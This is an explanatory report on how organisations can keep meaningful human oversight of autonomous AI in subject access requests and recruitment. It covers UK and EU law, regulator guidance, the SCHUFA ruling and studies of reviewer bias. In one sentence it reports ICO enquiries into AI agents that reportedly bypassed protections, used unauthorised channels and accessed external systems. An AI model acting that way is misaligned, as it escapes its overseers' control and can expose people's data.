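# Human oversight of autonomous AI in data-protection and HR work

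## The work, the systems and the rules

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people supervise the system, assess its outputs, and override or stop it. It now matters in practice in two kinds of office work where organisations let software complete steps that clerks and managers used to do: answering people's requests about their personal data, and hiring, assessing and dismissing staff. Both require reading a lot of text and then making a decision about a named person. Data-protection law covers both because both use personal data. The European Union also has a law on AI, whose duties for employment systems begin at the end of 2027.

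### Two cases

A rights request is a person's request to see, correct, erase or restrict the personal data that an organisation holds about them. The most common kind is the access request, which British lawyers call a subject access request (SAR). Employees in a grievance or dispute are among those who send SARs most often, according to National Law Review's *New ICO Guidance on AI-Assisted SARs*.

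A former employee who left on bad terms might ask the company for all the data it holds about them. That data is in the personnel file, the payroll system, email, chat channels and managers' notes. Staff have to confirm who is asking, find the material, work out which parts concern the requester, black out what would expose other people, and send the rest. UK law gives the company one month, plus up to two more if the request is complex. A request isn't complex just because it is long or because the requester used AI to write it. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, confirmed this in guidance of 11 November 2026. AI tools have made long, wide-ranging requests easy to write, so staff have more to process within the same time limit.

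The response to a request can wrongly leave out an email that the requester may never learn exists. It can also disclose a colleague's private details that should have been redacted to a requester who may be about to sue.

The other case is an employer with 100 jobs to fill and 10,000 applicants. Whatever method it uses, it will turn down at least 9,900 people. At ten minutes an application, reading everything would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year for one recruiter, so the employer has an obvious reason to let software do the first sort. If the software passes a weak candidate, an interviewer can notice the mistake, but if it rejects a strong one, the mistake is hard to discover because nobody meets that candidate.

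### From fixed rules to agents

The software in question spans several generations, and an organisation may run all of them at once.

| | The former employee's request | The 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Software spots the words "subject access request" in an email, opens a case and starts the one-month clock | An online form rejects anyone who answers "no" to a question about the right to work |
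| Scoring tools | Software ranks documents by how likely they are to concern the requester | Software scores CVs or online behavioural tests and ranks the applicants |
| AI agents | A system searches mailboxes and HR files, drafts the reply, redacts it and sends it | A system reads applications, writes to candidates for missing details, books interviews and sends rejections |

A scoring tool only produces a number or a ranking. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that uses tools and memory to complete a task with some autonomy. The ICO adopted a similar definition in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), that definition allows for agents that set their own intermediate objectives. For example, an agent told to answer the former employee's request may decide that the archived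 mailboxes are relevant and search them.

An autonomous step is a step in a process that an AI system completes and puts into effect without a human approving it first. Sending the reply is an autonomous step if the agent does it itself, but not if a privacy officer reads the agent's draft and presses "send". The search may well be autonomous in both cases, which matters because an officer who reads only the draft cannot spot an email that the agent never found.

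It is hard to say how much of this work agents actually do. In *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, a report from early 2026, the ICO judged many uses unproven or still in development, though it listed privacy management and information governance among the promising ones. By October its tone had changed, and it disclosed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed external systems. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO now expects the level of autonomy to be a deliberate design choice, with approval thresholds that match the risk.

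Older tools may be making decisions without anyone having noticed. Suppose a scoring tool ranks the 10,000 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top 500 applications. The other 9,500 applicants have been excluded, though no person rejected them. The legal questions are whether this is a solely automated decision, meaning one with no meaningful human involvement, and whether it is a significant decision, meaning one with a legal effect on the person or an effect of similar weight. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, uses the term "automated decision-making" only for decisions that meet both conditions.

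Employers seem to get this wrong fairly often. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that when the ICO looked into recruitment, many employers described their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were producing the decisions. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, several of the employers did not know this or did not acknowledge it.

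### How common it is

Official surveys measure AI use in general much better than its use in data-protection and HR work. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found that around 12% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in September 2023, and around 35% in June 2026. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the latest share was 49%. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, published by data.europa.eu, uses figures from the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, and puts EU adoption at 8.1% of businesses in 2023 and 20% in 2025. In these totals, a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as one that lets an agent reject job applicants.

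The nearest official figure for decisions about people is far smaller. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, as did about 10% of the large ones, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's costs and effects. The ICO suggests the figure is low because many systems keep a person somewhere in the process, so firms classify them as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". But its own recruitment findings raise the possibility that some firms that claim to have a person in the process do not really have one, in which case 1% is an undercount. The size of any undercount is unknown because the ICO spoke to a selection of employers, which gives no rate for the economy as a whole.

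In 2024, 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of automated uses were fully autonomous, according to Bank of England figures cited by the ICO. The ICO's assessment has no comparable breakdown for HR departments or privacy teams.

The same assessment cites government research on oversight in organisations that have adopted AI. In that research, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and a company can truthfully say it checks every output and still miss most of the errors.

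### Who does what, and when

Data-protection law assigns responsibility by role. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for that use. A processor is an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's instructions, such as a software supplier. In both running cases the employer is the controller, and it keeps that responsibility when it buys a tool from a vendor. The firm that provides the redaction software or the CV-screening service will usually be its processor.

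A data protection officer (DPO) advises an organisation on data-protection law and monitors its compliance. Public authorities must appoint one, as must organisations whose core business involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale. The DPO may well have views on how the company should answer its former employee, but the company remains responsible for the answer.

According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, accountability under data-protection law requires an organisation to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it does. A company that handled the request perfectly but kept no record of how it did so has met only the first requirement.

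Organisations have four main ways to supervise an AI system. In prior review, a human examines a case and can change the outcome before it takes effect. For example, a privacy officer reads the redacted bundle before the company sends it. Escalation means passing a case from the AI system, or from a first reviewer, to a person with the authority to decide it. If the agent finds letters from the company's solicitors in the former employee's file, it should escalate, because a mistake could reveal confidential legal advice.

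An audit log is a lasting record of what a system and its human reviewers did, detailed enough to reconstruct a decision. Sampling means checking a subset of outputs to estimate how often the system makes mistakes. The employer might pull 200 of the rejected applications and ask experienced recruiters to assess them without knowing what the software concluded.

```
BEFORE                          DURING             AFTER

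AI system works on the case
  -> escalation, if in doubt
  -> prior review          ->   decision      ->   sampling of
                                takes effect       finished cases

|<----------------------- audit log ----------------------->|
```

The diagram simplifies a little. A rejected applicant's complaint can trigger an escalation after the event, and a cautious employer may sample a batch of rejections before sending them. But what each instrument can achieve depends largely on where it sits in the process. Prior review can prevent a particular applicant from being wrongly rejected. Sampling after the event comes too late for that, but it yields an error rate, and a high enough rate gives the employer reason to reopen the whole batch. The log doesn't correct errors by itself, but a reviewer, a regulator or a court will need it when the applicant asks what happened.

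### The rules and their dates

Two European laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, and the EU's AI Act governs AI systems according to the risk they pose. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. In the United States, rules on hiring tools come from federal discrimination law and from state and city laws that vary by place.

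- 25 May 2018: the GDPR starts to apply, with its right of access and its restrictions on solely automated significant decisions.
- 2 February 2025: the AI Act's first prohibitions start to apply. One of them bans emotion recognition in the workplace, with limited exceptions.
- 5 February 2026: new UK rules on automated decisions, articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, take effect.
- 12 May 2026: the UK regulator comes under a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.
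- 27 July 2026: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force and postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.
- Spring 2027: the ICO plans to publish guidance on agentic AI.
- 2027, at the earliest: the UK code of practice takes effect.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start to apply to employment systems.

In February 2026 the UK loosened its rule on significant decisions made solely by automated means. The old rule prohibited them except under specific conditions. The new one allows them in more circumstances, provided the organisation puts safeguards in place. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that stricter rules remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The EU has not followed, as Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026)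 points out, and fully automated hiring decisions remain much more constrained there. An employer that recruits in both cities may therefore be able to run a screening process lawfully in London but not in Paris.

UK organisations are still working from draft guidance on automated decision-making. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft between 31 March and 29 May, and commentators expected the final text that summer. The ICO later listed it for "Winter 2026". On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, and no final version had appeared by early December.

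The date for the agentic AI guidance comes from *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, a post by the ICO's William Malcolm (2026). The post is mainly about consumer products, so it is not yet clear how much the guidance will help HR departments. The code of practice will carry more weight than either piece of guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

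On 30 September 2026 the regulator's functions passed from the ICO to a new body, the Information Commission, with the same role and powers, as the government announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission still calls itself "ICO" in its publications.

In the EU, the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system, so the software screening the 10,000 applicants is high-risk. Software that only helps to answer access requests is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the former employee has to rely on the GDPR. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains this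 point and also warns businesses against counting on another delay, since the new dates are fixed and no longer depend on when technical standards are ready.

The AI Act has a large exception for older systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer that installs a screening tool in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep using it without being subject to the high-risk rules, though the GDPR would apply to every applicant it screened.

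## Deciding which steps may run without a human

Answering an access request and screening applicants both include clerical steps that software can do alone and a few steps that can seriously harm someone. An organisation therefore has to split each workflow into steps before deciding which ones may run without a human. A good place to divide a workflow is wherever something takes effect: a message is sent, a record changes, or a case is removed from those a person will review. Removed cases are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens.

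The steps for the former employee's request might be to open the case, confirm the requester's identity, choose which systems to search, search them, discard irrelevant documents, make redactions, decide whether to withhold or refuse anything, and send the response. For the 10,000 applicants, the steps might be to acknowledge applications, check eligibility, request missing details, score applicants, shortlist candidates, book interviews, and send rejections.

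### Four questions about each step

1. Is it a decision about a person?
2. Is the decision significant?
3. Is a human meaningfully involved before it takes effect?
4. Can the organisation undo it?

Questions 1 to 3 come from data-protection law. The UK's special rules apply only if the answer is yes to questions 1 and 2 and no to question 3, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). A step outside those rules must still comply with the rest of data-protection law.

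The ICO reads "decision" broadly, as any outcome of analysis or consideration that may affect what happens to a person or engage their rights. One of its examples is a lettings platform that looks at someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or blocks the lease. Opening a case file isn't a decision because it involves no analysis of the requester. Scoring a CV is a decision if the score affects who gets an interview.

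On question 2, a non-legal effect still counts if it has an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. The ICO lists recruitment and promotion among the areas to check, and treats a factory worker's pay as significant when an algorithm sets it shift by shift. A film recommendation usually isn't significant. The same step can also affect a few people far more than most. For example, an automatically chosen interview slot matters little to most applicants, but if the system treats no reply as a withdrawal, it shuts out a candidate who is caring for a child at that hour. The ICO wants an organisation to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell who will be significantly affected.

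Question 4 is a practical addition, because some steps that are not significant decisions can still do permanent damage. Someone can move a misfiled document back to the right folder, but nobody can undo the disclosure if an agent sends the former employee a colleague's medical note. Legal 500 reports that the ICO's October 2026 call for evidence on agentic AI cited human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging way to control agents. Sending documents outside the organisation is an obvious candidate for such approval. A delay sometimes helps, because an employer that holds its rejection emails for three days can still stop them during that time.

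### What counts as meaningful involvement

Most disputes will be about question 3, because nearly every process has a person in it somewhere. The ICO's draft gives five criteria, which it says are not exhaustive:

- timing: the person reviews the case before the outcome applies, while they can still change it;
- influence: the review can affect the outcome;
- authority: the person has the discretion and the power to alter the decision;
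- training: the person understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- regard to the data: the person takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

Two of the ICO's employment examples show the difference between meaningful human involvement and a solely automated decision. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful even though software collected all the evidence. In the other, an algorithm assesses a factory worker's performance and sets their pay, and nobody reviews or adjusts the result, so the decision is solely automated.

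Designing or building the system does not count as human involvement in a decision, since it happens long before the system is used on any particular person. Typing in the data doesn't count either, nor does a review that happens only if someone complains. In the ICO's example, a bank sets credit limits automatically and a human looks at a case only after the customer challenges it, so the original decision remains solely automated.

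Spot checks fail for a similar reason, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, not ad hoc. If the employer whose recruiter opened only the top 500 applications had experienced recruiters carefully examine 200 of the other 9,500, the remaining 9,300 decisions would still be solely automated.

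This is strict, and it is expensive for a large employer because someone would have to review all 9,500. Many of the employers the ICO examined described their tools as decision support. An employer that cannot afford the reviews should stop describing its tools that way and ask whether the law allows it to make these decisions automatically.

### Prohibition in the EU, permission in the UK

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses special category data, which includes trade-union membership, it is allowed only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law.

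Consent is a weak basis in employment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers it unlikely that workers and applicants can give it freely, given the employer's power over them. Employers are therefore left with contractual necessity. In their guidelines on article 22, the European regulators accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated means to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer in Paris with 10,000 applicants could argue that it has the same need, but it would have to show that less intrusive methods would not work.

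The new UK rules allow solely automated significant decisions by default, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the regime as "a right of challenge with safeguards". However, the organisation cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, as its legal basis. If the decision rests even partly on special category data, the organisation also needs the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest condition together with either contractual necessity or legal authority.

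The restriction on special category data affects HR because CVs mention illnesses, disabilities and union posts, and absence records contain a lot of health information. A language model that reads a whole CV may use these details even if the employer doesn't want it to. An employer that relies on the looser UK rule therefore has to keep them out of the system or show that they played no part in the decision.

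### The proposal to change article 22

The European Commission wants to loosen the EU rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. This package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft that marks edits to the Commission's proposal, contains a recital under which a controller could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. The employer in Paris would no longer have to argue that people could not do the sifting.

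AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban, as did EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. Member states seem to have been receptive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of article 22.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists no change to article 22 among the GDPR amendments. In Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The full Parliament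 had not adopted a position by late October (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*), and negotiations cannot start until it does. For now, article 22 applies unchanged, and an employer would be unwise to base a hiring process on the Commission's version.

### When a score is the decision

Vendors and employers often say that a tool only produces a score and that people make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained in general terms but declined to disclose the factors and their weights, and maintained that its clients made the decisions.

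The Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the loan applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also confirmed that article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't know about it or object.

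The case was about credit, but the reasoning applies easily to a vendor that scores job candidates for employers. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but an employer can measure its own reliance by counting how many low-scoring candidates its recruiters put through. If they put through three out of 9,500, the score determines the decision. Article 22 is concerned with who or what decides, so a decision can be solely automated even if the score is accurate and the recruiters are right to follow it.

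Because the judgment came after Brexit, UK courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. The ICO reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. In its draft, it tells organisations to consider how heavily a decision relies on profiling, since reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

### The Dutch regulator's questions

The Dutch data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has produced the more practical guide to question 3. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final tool that July. The tool consists of questions and examples under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. In the draft, the AP stresses that the tool is not a checklist, because some questions will not fit some processes.

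The questions about people test whether the reviewer adds anything, by asking whether they have information the algorithm lacks and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. In the AP's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, but a reviewer would quickly see that the employee had been at the dentist. The AP warns that if reviewers have no room for such judgements, the decision could still count as solely automated.

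The AP's technology questions cover how the screen influences the reviewer. A red risk score suggests guilt, and a bare yes-or-no choice can rule out a tailored solution that the reviewer would once have found. The process questions cover time, workload and authority, including whether reviewers can use their formal authority in practice. In one example, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the error. In a real case from Poland, a handbook told employment-service staff that the system recorded every change they made. The staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely overrode the algorithm.

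Governance covers the organisation's own duties, which are a written policy, training, testing, and an assessment of the risks to people's data before the system goes live. The AP cites an Austrian ruling that a controller must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The AP also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the system, as a starting point for further investigation.

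The tool doesn't settle what counts as a "decision" or when an effect is significant, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledged in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). It helps with question 3 but leaves questions 1 and 2 open.

The AP has been more definite about software that selects cases for checks. In 2024 it advised the Dutch government on the use of such software by the tax, benefits and customs authorities. According to a parliamentary paper published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, the AP advised that no specific law is needed if the software only helps staff judge whether to make enquiries, and any consequences follow only after meaningful human handling. Among other conditions, the organisation must examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

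Recruiters should be careful about borrowing this reasoning. An official looks at each person a tax office selects for a check, so the people who may suffer from the selection get human review. When a recruiter selects the top 500 of 10,000 applicants, nobody looks at the 9,500 who suffer by being left out.

### A fixed eligibility rule

In the ICO's draft view, an online form that rejects applicants who say they don't have the right to work probably isn't making a decision, because a human already made it by setting the rule and the system only applies it. The ICO compares this to a business choosing in advance which payment cards it accepts.

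The exemption seems to cover the right-to-work question, but it is narrower than it looks. The ICO also holds that designing a system is not meaningful involvement in its decisions, which is consistent with the exemption only if the rule leaves the system nothing to evaluate. A form that asks for years of experience and rejects any answer below five applies a rule. A language model that infers from a CV that the applicant has four years' experience is evaluating the applicant, even if a fixed threshold is applied afterwards. A scorecard with forty weighted criteria is harder to classify, because people wrote every line of it but its output is plainly a judgement about a person.

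Article 22 does not expressly exempt simple rules, and the AP's tool covers them too, though the AP thinks human intervention is generally easy to organise in these cases. An EU employer is safer if someone confirms rejections based on simple rules, which takes seconds per case. Simple rules also produce errors, and the AP gives the example of an address field that is blank because the person has a protected address. Applicants also tick the wrong box, so the form should show them the consequence and let them correct the answer before the rejection is sent.

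### Many small steps

Suppose an agent handles applications before any scoring begins. It sets aside CVs it cannot read, closes files when candidates don't answer a query within five days, merges apparent duplicates, removes people whose salary expectations look too high, and drops those who seem unavailable on the start date. Each step looks like administration. If each removes 10% of the applicants who reach it, about 5,900 of 10,000 remain (10,000 × 0.9⁵). A recruiter who then carefully reviews every remaining application will not see the roughly 4,100 people already removed.

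Legal 500 reports that the ICO, in its call for evidence, noted that an agent's decisions can together produce a significant effect without meaningful human involvement, and said that organisations must assess the whole workflow. One human input in a chain of machine decisions may not be enough. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) says the concern extends to outcomes that result from a mix of automated and human decisions. The ICO may refine its current expectations in later guidance, but they fit the five criteria, since the recruiter had no influence over the 4,100 cases that never arrived.

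Besides assessing each step, the organisation has to follow individual applicants through the whole process and check whether any could be eliminated without a person having looked at their case. If that happens, the process as a whole has made a solely automated decision, however trivial each step is. With fixed software, someone can trace every route on paper. An agent may choose different steps each time, so it is easier to control the points where an application can be closed. The employer can let the agent set an application aside but not close it, and have a person review everything set aside before the vacancy closes.

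### An automated refusal of an access request

An agent might conclude that the former employee's request is excessive and send a refusal. The refusal could be lawful, since controllers may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it is unclear whether it counts as a significant decision.

There is a good case that withholding someone's data from them has a legal effect. The ICO defines a legal effect as something that affects a person's legal status or legal rights, and access to one's own data is a legal right. People also need access to exercise other rights, since someone who doesn't know what data a company holds about them can hardly ask it to correct or erase that data. For a former employee preparing a claim, withheld emails might determine whether the claim is worth bringing.

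The opposing argument is that a refusal does not change the requester's right. The requester can still complain to the regulator or go to court, and if the refusal was wrong, the company has broken the law without changing anyone's legal position. The ICO's examples of legal effects are decisions such as refusing a visa or imposing a fine, which themselves change what a person may do or must pay. Its list of areas to check for similarly significant effects does not include access to one's own data. If every automated failure to honour a legal right were a significant decision, a payment system that wrongly rejected a supplier's invoice would also be making one.

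Whether a refusal can run without a human probably depends on the reason for it. Refusing an exact duplicate of a request the company answered yesterday is close to applying a fixed rule, whereas deciding that someone is acting in bad faith means evaluating that person. The Council's position would make such evaluations more common. Lewis Silkin explains that a request could count as excessive if the controller can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm.

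The ICO's draft chapter gives no example of a refused access request, so it remains open whether a refusal counts as significant. It is better to treat it as significant. Under the GDPR the controller has to demonstrate that a request was unfounded or excessive, and it will struggle to do so if no person reviewed the request. Human approval takes little effort as long as refusals are rare, while a wrong refusal can lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

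### Sorting the steps

The four questions sort steps into four classes. A step can run freely if it decides nothing important about anyone and is easy to reverse. It belongs under "run and sample" if errors matter but the organisation can find and repair them in time, or if the law permits a solely automated decision and the safeguards are in place. "Approve first" is for significant or irreversible steps where the system may propose an outcome and a person approves each case in a way that meets the five criteria. Under "never automate", software may gather the material, but a person decides without a proposed answer from the software.

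The law determines only part of this classification. UK law does not forbid automated dismissal outright, for example. Dismissal is in the strictest class because of a judgement about how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to repair. In the table, rejections are in different classes for the UK and the EU because the laws differ, but a cautious UK employer can always choose the stricter class.

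| Class | Access and erasure requests | Hiring and employment |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Opening the case; starting the clock; acknowledging receipt; removing exact duplicates of documents | Acknowledging applications; offering interview slots, with an easy way to ask for another |
| Run and sample | Searching mailboxes and files; sorting documents by relevance; proposing redactions | Copying facts from CVs into a form; in the UK, rejecting on a fixed eligibility answer, or on a score if the safeguards are in place and no special category data is used |
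| Approve first | Sending the reply; withholding documents; refusing a duplicate request; permanently erasing data | In the EU, rejecting any applicant; everywhere, formal warnings and individual changes to pay |
| Never automate | Deciding that a requester is acting abusively; reconsidering a refusal after a complaint | Dismissal; the human review owed to someone who contests an automated decision |

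## Making human review before a decision effective

Every step in the "approve first" class depends on a person noticing when the system is wrong. A reviewer can meet all five of the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement and still approve most of the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested how often people catch such mistakes, and most results are discouraging.

The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It affects experts too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the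 wrong ones when a correction took extra work or when they already thought well of AI.

### Two experiments on biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 adults in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight badly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

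The first round had no AI. The other three came with recommendations from a simulated system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For moderate bias, the researchers used rates of racial preference they had measured in real language models, or the same rates with the preference reversed. The severely biased system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

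Without AI, participants favoured the White candidates in 49% of rounds for well-paid jobs and 41% for badly paid ones, and the researchers found no significant preference for either group. With severely biased recommendations, participants favoured whichever group the AI favoured about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and about 85% for badly paid ones. The study's headline figure of "up to 90%" applies only to severe bias in well-paid jobs. Moderate bias had a smaller effect, but participants matched it even more closely. Where the AI favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time.

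Because the four candidates were equally good, no single choice was a mistake. The bias appears only when someone adds up the choices, so a recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time would have trouble seeing it. Participants also had little reason to disagree with the AI because the candidates were equally qualified, and people might disagree with it more often when one candidate is clearly stronger.

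Distrusting the AI gave participants little protection from its bias. Those who rated its recommendations as poor still moved a long way towards its choices when it severely favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs. Taking an implicit association test before screening CVs may have helped. The test is a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious links between race and status, and participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. However, none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, so this result is too weak to justify buying a training programme. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference.

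*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two job or loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

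About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias.

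Even so, the generic AI's bias affected the decisions. Professionals without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it in favour of applicants they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots.

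In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Centre's account, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends such guidance. It also recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring outcomes continuously.

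The two experiments used different tasks, incentives and participants, so it is hard to say why one group copied the AI and the other often ignored it. A reviewer can let the system's errors through and add new ones, so an organisation has to watch for both.

### A recruitment firm where review helped

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches over 27 months.

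The study measured the proportion of available women who were selected, divided by the proportion of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women are underrepresented. The ratio was 0.699 for the AI's top recommendations alone, 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves, and 0.854 for those who looked at the list and then searched.

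Kaya and Bogers also split the last group's choices by where the candidates came from. The ratio was 0.791 among candidates contacted from the AI's list and 0.876 among those the recruiters then found themselves. Reviewing the list made it fairer, but not quite as fair as ordinary searching. The rest of the improvement came from people the AI had not recommended, so it would be lost if reviewers could only accept or reject the AI's suggestions.

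The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how hard a job looked, so the two sets of jobs may differ in other ways. The ratio also measures gender balance, not whether the recruiters contacted the right people, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. Still, these were professionals doing their normal work, which is rare in this field. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of the research is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

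### When review adds more errors than it removes

A simple formula shows what these findings mean for a whole process. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers detect and correct, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. The error rate after review is:

```
e(1 - d) + (1 - e)f
```

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Suppose reviewers detect 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. These figures are only illustrative. For 10,000 decisions they give:

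| | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 200 | 80 |
| Correct outputs the reviewers overturn | 190 | 196 |
| Errors after review | 390 (3.9%) | 276 (about 2.8%) |

The same reviewers improve the weaker system's results but worsen the better system's. Review adds more mistakes than it removes when the error rate e is below the break-even point of f/(d + f), which is about 3.2% here.

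The formula assumes that every case has a right answer, that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one, and that reviewers perform equally well whatever the system's error rate. The last assumption is probably too optimistic, because the EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when failures are rare, so d is likely to fall as the system improves. The formula also misses the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues studied, where each choice is defensible on its own but the pattern across choices is wrong.

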